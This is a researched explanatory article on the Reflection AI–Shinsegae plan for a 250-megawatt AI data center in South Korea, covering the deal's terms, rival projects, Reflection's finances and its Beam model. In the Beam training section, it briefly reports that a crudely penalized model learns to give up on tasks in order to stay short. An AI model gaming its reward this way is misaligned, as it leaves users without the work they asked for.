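# Reflection AI and Shinsegae Group's Plan for a 250-Megawatt AI Data Center in South Korea

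## What did Reflection AI and Shinsegae announce in March 2026?

On March 16, 2026, the US startup Reflection AI and the South Korean retail conglomerate Shinsegae Group signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) in San Francisco to build a 250-megawatt AI data center in South Korea. Former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection in 2024 to develop AI models. Shinsegae runs hypermarkets, department stores and online shops, and develops property. The data center would run Reflection's models on Nvidia chips for Korean companies and public agencies. Shinsegae described it as larger than any AI data center built or planned in the country. The Trump administration welcomed the deal as a success for its program to export American AI. An MOU states what the parties intend to do and does not usually oblige them to build or pay for anything. In mid-September, *신동빈 'AX'·정용진 '동맹'…같은 듯 다른 AI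 승부수* (구, 2026) reported that the partners were still working on the choice of a site and the joint company that is to carry out the project.

Press reports give two dates for the announcement because of the time difference. Seoul is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco in March, so when it is 8 a.m. on Monday in San Francisco, Tuesday is starting in Seoul. The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026), a wire story from AFP, dates the announcement to Tuesday. MLex's *Reflection AI, Shinsegae partner to build large AI data center* (2026), a summary of Shinsegae's own statement, dates the signing to Monday. A later article, The Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*, places the signing in San Francisco but gives the Korean date, March 17.

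### What the partners plan to build

*Insights from Recent U.S. Data Center* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines data centers as "physical facilities that house large-scale IT systems such as servers and storage". In an AI data center, most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, which takes a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models takes the same kind of work, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use for it. The owner of an AI data center earns money by renting out parts of it. Financial News' *An AI-Centric Business Overhaul, a Fresh Challenge for Shinsegae* (2026) describes the business as offering other firms storage space and AI computing services.

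Reflection and Shinsegae call their project a "sovereign AI factory". "AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center built to run AI models. Nvidia's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* uses the term for several Korean projects, including sites where Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each install up to 50,000 GPUs. "Sovereign AI" means AI that a country can run and control on its own soil and under its own laws, though people disagree about how much control the term requires.

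The 250 megawatts is the center's power capacity, the rate at which it could draw electricity. That is enough to run about 125,000 electric kettles at once, at about two kilowatts each. Several reports confused this rate with a quantity. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* gives the center "an annual capacity of 250 megawatts of electricity", but megawatts already measure a rate, so "annual" doesn't apply. The AFP story uses the looser phrase "energy capacity". Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that drew 250 megawatts continuously for a year would use about 2.19 million megawatt-hours. According to DigitalToday's summary of its report, The Wall Street Journal compared the center's capacity to the electricity use of a small US city.

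The industry sizes AI data centers in megawatts because the supply of electricity limits how many chips a building can run. Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW* reports that the Korean internet company Naver expects about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs at a 200-megawatt site. That is about two kilowatts per chip, including a share of the power for other equipment and, presumably, cooling. At the same ratio, Shinsegae's 250 megawatts would power about 125,000 GPUs. Neither partner has given a GPU count, and this estimate could be well off because newer chips tend to draw more power.

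The 250-megawatt figure is also uncertain because Shinsegae spoke only of "power capacity". Operators sometimes quote the capacity of the whole grid connection, which has to cover cooling and power losses as well as the computers, and sometimes only the computing part. BizHanKook's *Shinsegae's Bet on AI Infrastructure* lists 100 megawatts of supply for 64 megawatts of computing equipment at a data center in Yongin, south of Seoul. If Shinsegae meant the grid connection and the ratio is the same as at Yongin, the computers would get about 160 megawatts.

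The remaining part of the announcement concerns the AI models. Training a model produces a very large set of numerical values, called weights, which determine how it responds to users. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send their questions there. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the weights. A bank or a ministry with enough GPUs can then run the model on its own machines and train it further on its own documents, without sending its questions, the answers or its documents to the developer. The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae Group to Build Korea's Largest AI Data Center* loosely describes this as a freedom to "modify the model structure", though users who adapt such a model mostly adjust the weights and leave the structure alone.

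### The terms

Most public information about the agreement comes from two company statements, one in English and one in Korean. In the English statement, a joint press release titled *Reflection and Shinsegae Group to Build Korean Sovereign AI Factory* (Reflection AI, 2026), the companies announced an MOU for "a sovereign AI cloud to serve enterprises and agencies", meaning computing and AI services that customers reach over a network. They also gave the planned capacity, said they would proceed in phases, and divided the work between them. Shinsegae's Korean statement, evidently the source of the same-day coverage in Seoul, gave more detail on the next steps. In *신세계, 미국 정부 AI 수출 1호..국내 최대 규모 AI 데이터 센터 건립*, 최 (2026) reported in Break News that the two companies would set up a joint venture before the end of 2026, and that Shinsegae would then consult the relevant agencies and local governments.

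A joint venture is a company that two or more partners own together. Its founding documents have to specify how much each partner pays in, what share each holds and who appoints the managers, all of which an MOU can leave vague. Once it exists, it can buy land, borrow money and sign contracts in its own name. The English release doesn't mention a joint venture. Oladimeji (2026), in *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center*, lists each side's duties "under the JV agreement", but in March the companies only intended to form a joint venture, as he writes one sentence earlier.

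The partners would add capacity in steps, so 250 megawatts is the size of the finished project. They did not give the size of the first step. Building in steps lets a company spread the cost, wait for customers and grid connections, and stop early if it chooses.

The companies plan to rent out computing power and sell AI systems adapted to each client. Korean reports use the term "full-stack", meaning that one supplier offers every layer, from the chips to the finished application. According to DigitalToday, Reflection also intends to develop models suited to Korean language and culture.

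According to the joint release, Reflection provides "chips, models, and full-stack engineering", and Shinsegae handles the building, land, power supply, permits and financing. Oladimeji adds that Reflection would design and operate the equipment inside the building.

The accounts differ on financing. The Korea Times repeats the release and assigns financing to Shinsegae, as does DigitalToday in its summary of the Wall Street Journal. 최, who wrote from the Korean side, does not mention it. BizHanKook lists the financing structure, along with the site, power and licenses, among the things that will take shape only after the joint venture exists. These accounts can all be true, because to "secure" financing could mean either spending Shinsegae's own money or raising it from banks and outside investors. The release also says that Reflection will provide the GPUs, but does not specify whether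 Reflection would buy them or only arrange for Nvidia to deliver them to a company that Shinsegae funds.

It is also less certain who would run the finished center than Oladimeji's account suggests. The Asia Business Daily describes the MOU as one for "joint construction and operation", and Shinsegae said it wants to become a leading AI cloud provider itself. The two descriptions are compatible if Reflection's engineers look after the machines while Shinsegae, or the joint venture, holds the contracts with customers. The companies have not said whether they would divide the work this way.

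Shinsegae was most confident about the chips. According to DigitalToday, it said it could plan a center of this size because it had secured GPUs, and The Asia Business Daily refers to a deal under which Nvidia would supply them. The companies gave no quantity, price or delivery date, and Nvidia did not sign the MOU. 최 points to a $2 billion funding round in October 2025, in which Nvidia and others invested in Reflection at a valuation of $8 billion, as a sign that the chips will arrive smoothly. The investment gives Nvidia a reason to want Reflection to succeed, but it is not a supply contract. The public statements show more clearly that the companies intend to buy from Nvidia than that they have placed an order.

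### The ceremony and the stated reasons

The signing took place at the National AI Center, an office the US Department of Commerce opened in San Francisco the same day. The office houses export specialists and is not a data center, although The Korea Times calls it the "National AI Data Center". The department's International Trade Administration describes it in *National AI Center* as the "primary national gateway" for American AI companies that want government help selling abroad. Just before the opening, the commerce secretary met a group of venture capital investors and technology companies, according to BCIU's *Working Toward a Shared Vision for American AI Tech*.

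The official photograph of the signing shows Reflection's co-founders, chief executive Misha Laskin and chief technology officer Ioannis Antonoglou, with Shinsegae's chairman, Chung Yong-jin (spelled "Yongjin Chun" in the English release), and its head of strategy, Lim Young-rok. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, stood in the middle. He called the partnership "a historic milestone for the Korean government, Korean businesses, and Korean customers" and promised active support, but did not say what form it would take. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), released the same day, announced that the export program would start taking proposals on April 1, so the partners signed before any company could have gone through its selection process.

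The companies said in their release that the South Korean government also supports the agreement. They quoted no Korean official, and none appears in the photograph.

The two sides had known each other for about three months. In December 2025, while Chung was in the United States for a Christmas dinner hosted by Vice President JD Vance, Laskin visited him in Florida to propose working together. According to The Asia Business Daily, they discussed whether Shinsegae's retail business could use the AI agents that Reflection was developing, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks without constant human instruction. The published accounts do not explain how the talks moved from retail to a 250-megawatt data center, which is a much larger undertaking.

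The partners gave different public reasons for the project. Laskin emphasized openness and national control. He said there was "a narrow window" to keep the foundations of AI from ending up in the hands of a few, and he promised infrastructure that South Korea "can control, audit and evolve on its own terms". He was blunter with the Wall Street Journal. In DigitalToday's rendering, he called open models "a Trojan horse that brings in infrastructure like chips, software and applications", and said that Reflection was working to keep other countries from depending on Chinese infrastructure. The Trojan horse image fits poorly with a pitch based on the customer's independence, but it explains the commercial logic, which is that a model anyone can download creates demand for the chips and software that run it.

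Chung said the center would be "a growth opportunity for Shinsegae" and "a pivot point for the Korean AI ecosystem", and that industries without AI will not survive. Shinsegae expects to use the technology in its shops to manage stock, plan deliveries and recommend products.

### What the MOU commits the partners to

The document's full title, in The Asia Business Daily's translation, is "Strategic Partnership MOU for the Establishment of the Korea Sovereign AI Factory". Its legal force depends on its wording, not its title. Parties to an MOU often make a few clauses binding, such as a duty of confidentiality or a promise not to negotiate with rivals for a time, but leave the main project as a statement of intent. The companies' release describes the memorandum without reproducing it, so readers cannot tell from it whether this one contains such clauses. Unless the text has unusual terms,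 either partner could withdraw from the data center project without owing the other the cost of building it. An MOU does give both sides a signed, shared plan and a basis for spending money on site surveys, engineering studies and lawyers.

Shares in Shinsegae I&C, the group's information technology subsidiary, rose by the exchange's daily limit on March 17, before the plan was firm. The next morning they were up almost another 24 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shinsegae I&C Soars Over 23%*.

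The companies' announcement left out most of what a lender or local government would ask about first. It did not name a site, or even a province, and it did not give a price. The phrase "billions of dollars" comes from the Wall Street Journal's report. The companies also did not say how they would divide ownership of the joint venture, which customers, if any, had agreed to buy its services, or which generation of Nvidia chip they would install. The chip generation affects both the cost and how much computing 250 megawatts can deliver.

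Some of this is normal at such an early stage, though Korean partners in other projects have been more specific. When Busan signed an MOU with the investment firm IGIS Asset Management in June 2025, it announced two AI data centers in a named industrial complex, an investment of 1.8 trillion won and about 300 direct jobs (Busan Metropolitan City, *Busan Signs MOU with IGIS Asset Management Co., Ltd*, 2025). Naver and its partners said their 200-megawatt site would use Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip families. These details are also plans, and an MOU makes them no more binding, but outsiders can check progress against them. Reflection and Shinsegae also set no opening date. Their only deadline is to found the joint venture by the end of 2026.

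## Would it be South Korea's largest AI data center?

Shinsegae's March 2026 claim that the data center would be South Korea's largest was wrong if taken literally, because larger projects were already public. The planned 250 megawatts did appear to exceed the capacity of any AI data center then open or under construction in the country. That changed on November 28, 2026, when GS Group, an energy, retail and construction conglomerate, broke ground on a 1,200-megawatt site, nearly five times the size of Shinsegae's plan.

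### Who made the claim

The claim that the center would be South Korea's largest seems to come from Shinsegae alone. Its joint English release with Reflection AI gives the capacity but doesn't compare it with other sites. In Korea, Shinsegae said the center would surpass every existing and planned AI data center in the country, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*. Other outlets dropped the attribution. The Korea Times put the claim in its headline, and 최 stated as fact that the site would far exceed anything built or planned. The Asia Business Daily reported that Shinsegae repeated the claim on April 17, when it announced a second project with Reflection, on AI for its shops.

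Korean AI data center projects are often called the country's largest. In June 2025, SK Group, a conglomerate with telecoms, chip and energy businesses, was preparing a 100-megawatt center in the southeastern port of Ulsan with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center in Ulsan* describes that project as the country's largest too.

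Whether the data center would be South Korea's largest depends on which projects count. The largest center open to customers is usually much smaller than the largest under construction, which is smaller than the largest planned. Shinsegae chose the hardest comparison, because "planned" includes every project that anyone had announced.

### The rivals in March 2026

Shinsegae's plan looked very large compared with finished and half-built centers. BizHanKook checked the claim in the week of the signing. Besides the Yongin site, which has 100 megawatts of supply, it listed a 60-megawatt center that Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, had announced for the city of Gumi, and a 40-megawatt one in Ansan. SK and AWS were building their 100-megawatt center in Ulsan. Even if only about 160 of Shinsegae's 250 megawatts went to the computers, as the ratio at Yongin would suggest, the center would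 be much larger than any of these.

At least three other planned centers had larger stated capacities than Shinsegae's. BizHanKook identified one of them, Naver's Gak Sejong campus, which Naver intended to expand in phases to 270 megawatts, and concluded that Shinsegae's project was "one of the largest" of those recently announced. The 20-megawatt difference between the two projects is too small to show which is larger, since the companies may have measured capacity differently.

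The second was in South Jeolla, a southwestern province with a lot of renewable energy. In February 2026 the province said that a 300-megawatt data center in Gangjin and a 200-megawatt one in Jangseong were going through administrative procedures, according to Smart City Korea (2026), a government portal. The province hoped that construction at Gangjin would start in June. Shinsegae could argue that neither Gangjin nor Gak Sejong counts, because its claim was about AI data centers and these may be general-purpose sites, which also store files and run ordinary software. But the line between the two types is blurry, and the province presented its data centers as part of its plan to become the country's "AI capital".

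That answer doesn't work for the third project, which its backers explicitly described as an AI data center and which was up to twelve times as large as Shinsegae's. In February 2025, South Jeolla confirmed a plan for a center of up to 3 gigawatts, costing up to $35 billion, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *World's largest AI data center to be built in Korea* reported. The site was to be Solaseado, a new business town that a developer is building in Haenam County. The company behind the plan was Fir Hills, part of a venture co-founded by Brian Koo, a grandson of the founder of the electronics group LG. Later that month, the provincial governor flew to California to sign a memorandum of agreement with Fir Hills, replacing an earlier memorandum of understanding, according to Capacity's *South Korea's Jeollanam-do province secures $35bn deal for world's largest AI data centre* (2025).

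Fir Hills planned to start building in the winter of 2025 and finish in 2028, Data Center Dynamics reported. The project had probably stalled by the time Shinsegae made its announcement. The province's February 2026 statement lists six data center projects that it was pursuing or had under way, but not the 3-gigawatt center. *삼성 투자 업은 BS그룹 해남 ′솔라시도′…개발 탄력 기대감* (조, 2026) reported in July that Solaseado had struggled to attract companies until Samsung promised to invest there.

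Shinsegae may therefore have left Fir Hills out because it no longer took the plan seriously. That would be reasonable, but Shinsegae's own plan was less developed. In March 2026 it had only a signed agreement, whereas Fir Hills had also had a site, a price range and a start date, and still did not reach construction. Counting every project with a signed memorandum as "planned" makes the Fir Hills project by far the largest, while also requiring land and permits rules out Shinsegae's.

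The most generous reading is that Shinsegae meant the largest active project designed specifically for AI. That claim was defensible in March, but only if all three larger plans are excluded.

### What changed by December

On June 29, 2026, the South Korean government announced three "megaprojects", one of which is a network of AI data centers outside the Seoul region. *정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차* (박, 2026) reports that the first stage is to provide 8.4 gigawatts by 2029. SK is to contribute 5 gigawatts, GS 2.4 and Naver 1. These add up to the full 8.4 gigawatts, so the total does not include Shinsegae's project.

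In 2024 South Korea had at least 325 working data centers of all kinds, with a combined capacity of a little over 2 gigawatts, according to 손 (2026), in *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*. That is an average of about 6 megawatts each. Shinsegae's 250 megawatts would equal roughly an eighth of the 2024 total, which helps explain why it sounded like a record in March. Three months later, it was small compared with the government's plan.

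GS has gone furthest with a site of this size. It plans 2.4 gigawatts in Donghae, a city on the east coast, in two equal phases, and has started construction on the first. According to 장 (2026), in *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"*, the first phase will put 700 megawatts in an industrial complex and another 500 on additional land. GS expects to complete the first 100 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest in steps by 2029. It founded a company for the project in June and signed an agreement with the province and the city in July. Before the groundbreaking, it went through the grid impact assessment (the review that a large new electricity user must pass), applied for building permits and met with residents. It also rerouted an underground power line to avoid a local street market.

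Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea* calls the GS project the country's first gigawatt-scale AI data center to begin construction. President Lee Jae Myung attended the groundbreaking, and his office said the project would become Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility. The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026) quotes that statement but itself says only that the campus should be "one of Asia's largest". Both descriptions refer to the full 2.4 gigawatts, and GS has not started the second half.

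SK and AWS are still building the Ulsan data center. Lee visited the construction site on November 21, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026). SK Telecom, the SK company in charge, said in July that it would expand the site to 1 gigawatt. In September, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, told reporters that Ulsan had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). He was talking about a planned addition to the original 100 megawatts and negotiations with large technology companies, not finished capacity, as *최태원 "울산 AI데이터센터 900MW 확대 상당히 진척…곧 발표 가능"* (김, 2026) makes clear. The original schedule had only 40 megawatts ready by November 2027 and the full 100 by February 2029.

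Naver has a financing contract, while SK has not announced one for its expansion. In July, Naver raised its month-old 55-megawatt plan to 200 megawatts and set a long-term target of 1 gigawatt for Gak Sejong, according to *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'* (이, 2026). On October 27, it completed a contract under which the investment firm Brookfield will put up to $9 billion into chips and data centers, according to *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진* (변, 2026). Shinsegae's 250 megawatts would exceed the 200 megawatts Naver plans next, but not Naver's 1-gigawatt target.

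The other projects that have reached construction or opened since March are smaller. At Solaseado, a company owned jointly by public bodies and a group of firms led by Samsung SDS is building the National AI Computing Center, which will have 80 megawatts when complete (한, 2026, *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*). Samsung SDS began work on its own center in Gumi in November, ten months after announcing it, and can double the capacity there if demand grows (Nam, 2026, *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi*). The only finished center among these projects is a 30-megawatt site in Seoul, which the industrial group Hyosung and the Singaporean operator ST Telemedia Global Data Centres opened in June, five years after they formed their partnership (Lee, 2026, *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul*).

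The table lists the projects by stage, as of early December 2026.

| Project | Backers | Capacity | Stage | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STT Seoul 1, Seoul | Hyosung, ST Telemedia | 30 MW | Open | Opened June 2026 | Lee |
| Ulsan | SK, AWS | 100 MW at first; 1 GW planned | Under construction | First operation in second half of 2027 | Lee |
| National AI Computing Center, Solaseado | Samsung SDS group, public bodies | 40 MW, then 80 MW | Under construction since August 2026 | Operation in 2028 | 한 |
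| Gumi | Samsung SDS | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | Under construction since November 2026 | Completion by end of 2028 | Nam |
| Donghae | GS | 1.2 GW in first phase; 2.4 GW planned | First phase under construction since November 2026 | First 100 MW in mid-2028, rest of phase by 2029 | 장 |
| Naver program | Naver, Brookfield, Nvidia | 200 MW next; 1 GW in the long term | Infrastructure contract signed | Contract completed October 2026 | 변 |
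| Reflection–Shinsegae | Reflection, Shinsegae | 250 MW | MOU signed | Joint venture due by end of 2026 | The Asia Business Daily |

GPU counts and investment totals don't support the claim either. SK planned about 60,000 GPUs for the first 100 megawatts at Ulsan, and the National AI Computing Center is to have 50,000 by 2030, but Shinsegae hasn't said how many its data center would have. Investment totals are even harder to compare. GS expects to spend 30 trillion won on the buildings and facilities at Donghae, and up to 120 trillion including GPUs and memory chips. Samsung has promised 17 trillion won for AI data centers at Solaseado, including the national center, but without a capacity figure, that sum doesn't show whether Samsung's sites would be larger or smaller than Shinsegae's.

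### Could it still open as the largest?

Much of the data center capacity announced in 2026 may never be built. The government's target for 2035 is 18.4 gigawatts, about nine times the capacity of all the country's data centers in 2024. *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부… "수요 절반은 뻥튀기"* (김, 2026) reports that experts worry most of these projects have no confirmed demand. Chey, whose group has promised the most, said in September that he worried about making huge investments for little return.

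If SK, GS and Naver all cut back sharply, 250 megawatts could again look large. If it were open today, Shinsegae's center would be the country's largest AI data center, judging by finished sites with public capacities. To be the largest when it opens, however, it would have to reach full size before GS passes 250 megawatts at Donghae, which on the current schedule will happen in 2028 or 2029. Samsung SDS is allowing about 26 months to build 60 megawatts at Gumi. A project that broke ground in December 2026 and took as long would finish in early 2029, and Shinsegae and Reflection were still choosing a site in mid-September. Their center could therefore open as the largest only if GS fell well behind schedule or stopped early.

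## Who is Reflection AI, and what would its models do there?

Reflection AI is a New York startup that develops AI models for coding and for agents. When it signed the MOU with Shinsegae in March 2026, it had not released a large open-weight model, so the partners were planning a data center for models that no outsider could test. Reflection released the first one, Beam, seven months later. The company says Beam is cheap to run for its abilities, but the model ranks well below the best Chinese open models. A single copy of Beam would use only a tiny part of a 250-megawatt site.

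### From coding agents to open models

*Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded the company in March 2024. Antonoglou had worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and on its successors. *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile by Reflection investor Sequoia Capital, describes two of those successors. AlphaZero started with random moves, knowing only the rules, and reached superhuman play in chess and shogi. MuZero also learned Atari games from the screen images, without being given the rules. Both relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Reflection later trained Beam partly in this way, on coding and other computer tasks. The company says that its team also includes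 researchers who worked on Google's language models PaLM and Gemini.

Reflection spent its first year out of public view, building agents that write software. Its early product, Asimov, used several agents to search long stretches of material and another to combine what they found. That version ran on other companies' models, according to the page for Chowdhery's talk *RL for Autonomous Coding*. Asimov is therefore evidence that Reflection could build an application, but not that it could train a large model of its own.

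The company changed direction in 2025 and presented itself as an American answer to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to a Particle News summary from October of that year, Reflection would publish its models' weights but keep the training data and the full training process private, and would earn money by selling systems to companies and to governments that want sovereign AI. The agreement with Shinsegae follows this plan closely.

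Reflection AI originally aimed to release the model in early 2026 but still had no public model in August, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Shinsegae may have seen unreleased work before it signed, but the public could judge the company only by its founders' records, the money they had raised and their promises.

### Investors, and Nvidia's several roles

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion in three steps, which FutureSearch lists with their valuations. It came out of stealth in March 2025 with $130 million from two early rounds, at a valuation of about $545 million. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. In March 2026 it raised roughly $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, meaning the company's value before the new investment. Laskin confirmed that valuation in April. The valuation had more than tripled in about five months,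 during which Reflection released no model.

Nvidia put about $800 million into the October 2025 round, by far the largest known share. It is also the main supplier of the chips Reflection uses, so part of its investment can return to it as chip sales, usually through cloud companies that buy the chips and rent them out. Nvidia is also a competitor of sorts. Forlini notes that its open model, Nemotron, was the most used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

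Nvidia's role may grow. On October 10, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was discussing a further investment in Reflection or a purchase of the whole company, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, describes another option, an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would take on the staff and technology without formally buying the company and could avoid a long review by regulators. Accounts differ on how far the talks have got. On November 30, Mark (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal*, still called them early-stage, while FutureSearch refers to reports of "advanced talks".

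If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, the Korean project's chip supplier would own its model developer, which should make chip deliveries more secure. If Nvidia instead hired Reflection's key staff without buying the company, Shinsegae could be left with a memorandum signed by a company that no longer had the people to carry it out.

### Computing power and government agreements

Reflection rents the computers on which it trains its models. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, for Nvidia GB300 chips and other hardware at the Colossus 2 data center (Axios, *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, 2026). In July it signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius, also for GB300 chips through 2029 (Constantin, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, 2026).

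These two contracts add up to about $7.3 billion, well above the $4.6 billion that Reflection has raised. Reflection could end up paying SpaceX less, because either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch. Three months' rent is $450 million. If Reflection stays for the full term, it will need new investors or a lot of paying customers. FutureSearch's central forecast is that Reflection's revenue will be running at $60 million a year by the end of 2027, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. A year's revenue at the central figure would cover about 12 days of the SpaceX lease. Reflection is therefore unlikely to buy the Korean center's chips with its own money, even though its joint release with Shinsegae lists chips among the things it provides.

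In May 2026, two months after signing with Shinsegae, Reflection agreed to supply its models to two US government departments. They were the Department of Energy, whose Genesis Mission applies AI to research at 17 national laboratories, and the Department of War, for use on classified networks. FutureSearch groups both agreements with the Shinsegae project as memoranda without a published price, and warns that such deals "can add $100M overnight or convert to nothing". Reflection had not yet released the models when Shinsegae and the two departments signed.

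### How Beam works

Reflection unveiled Beam on October 5, 2026, and published the model's weights, or learned values, on October 16. Beam has 501 billion weights, also called parameters, but uses only 23 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This design, called a mixture of experts, takes much less arithmetic than using every weight for every token.

Software first splits the user's text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The first part, called attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each list, so that the list for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The second part processes each list separately and holds most of the model's parameters. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of those parameters for every token.

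A mixture-of-experts model divides the second part into many smaller blocks, the experts, and adds a small component called a router. For each token, the router

1. gives every expert in the layer a score, based on the token's list of numbers;
2. selects the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest;
3. sends the token's list through the selected experts; and
4. adds up their results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

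If x is the token's list, E₁ to Eₖ are the selected experts and g₁ to gₖ are their weights, the result is g₁E₁(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x). The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, picks one and starts again. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. Training determines what each one responds to, which is often hard to describe.

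K-EXAONE, a Korean model from LG AI Research, has 128 experts, of which the router selects eight for each token, and one more that every token passes through, according to FuriosaAI's *K-EXAONE*. It has 236 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Beam has the same number of active parameters but more than twice as many in total, so it uses a smaller share for each token, about 4.6 percent.

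As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Beam would then need about 46 billion operations per token, compared with roughly a trillion for a dense model of the same total size. The computer still has to keep all 501 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may go to different experts.

Reflection trained Beam in two stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the next token in 23.8 trillion tokens of data, which took under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 GPUs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in isolated practice environments over four more weeks on 10,500 GPUs. This stage rewarded success and penalized unnecessary tokens.

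The penalty can backfire. Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model under a crude penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up is the easiest way to be brief. He said a very large amount of reinforcement learning taught Beam to finish the work and keep it short. He also made the strong claim, about his own product, that it did so without any tradeoff.

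### How Beam compares with other open models

Beam ranks in the middle of the field, according to Reflection's own figures. It scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 88.3. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, Beam scored 80.9, ahead of the 77.6 scored by Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

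The company prefers to compare Beam with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and says that Beam is competitive with it on coding and agent tasks and matches it on difficult reasoning tests. But GLM-5.2 was no longer Z.ai's best model. Epoch AI, a research group, dates its release to June 16, 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. A summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), covers the rest of Reflection's table. Beam trails GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on every test for which the table gives a score, and Kimi K3 on all but one. It also trails DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a model of similar size, on seven of nine tests.

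Reflection therefore sells Beam mainly on efficiency. It says Beam matches GLM-5.2 on reasoning with a quarter to a third of the computing. Part of the saving comes from using fewer active parameters. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion for each token, according to IT之家's *对标中国AI模型* (2026), or 1.7 times as many as Beam. To account for the rest, Beam would have to solve the same problems in about half as many tokens, which is plausible because its training penalized long answers.

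The claim has several weaknesses. Reflection called the figure approximate and estimated the computing from active parameters instead of measuring it. This estimate leaves out some of the computing for attention, which grows with the length of the text, and the time chips spend moving data. Reports also differ on which models Beam is compared with, since Forlini gives the same factor of three to four for its advantage over Western open models, and GLM-5.2 is Chinese. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam also compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but Reflection's chart of scores against tokens does not include DeepSeek.

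Customers pay for tokens, not for computation. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with twice the price per token is still cheaper if it needs a third as many. Reflection had not set a price for its own service when it released the weights, so buyers could count the tokens a task used but could not work out what it would cost on that service.

Independent evidence supports the claim that Beam is efficient better than it supports any claim that Beam leads. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, said Beam looked likely to be among the most token-efficient open models at its level. But one FutureSearch page gives Beam 30 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind the leader. Another FutureSearch page uses a newer version of the index with a different scale, on which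 Beam scores about 17.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 46.5. Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines Lab, scores about 30.6, which puts that American competitor well ahead of Beam after it lost to Beam on one test in October.

Korean customers may not end up using Beam, because even on a fast schedule the data center would open years from now, and Reflection reportedly plans a larger model for early 2027. FutureSearch gives the company only an 8 to 11 percent chance of leading the open-weight ranking at any moment before 2028. Its models could be useful to Korean customers without leading that ranking, but those customers could also download a stronger model instead.

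### What Korean customers could do with it

Little is public about how well Beam handles Korean. Its reported scores cover only coding, reasoning and agent tasks, and Artificial Analysis leaves multilingual ability out of the main score used for its ranking, measuring it separately. A model that repairs software well may still write clumsy official Korean or misread a Korean contract. K-EXAONE, a domestic model from LG, officially supports Korean, and its weights are also available. Reflection said in March that it would develop models suited to Korean language and culture, so it will have to show that they offer more than K-EXAONE does.

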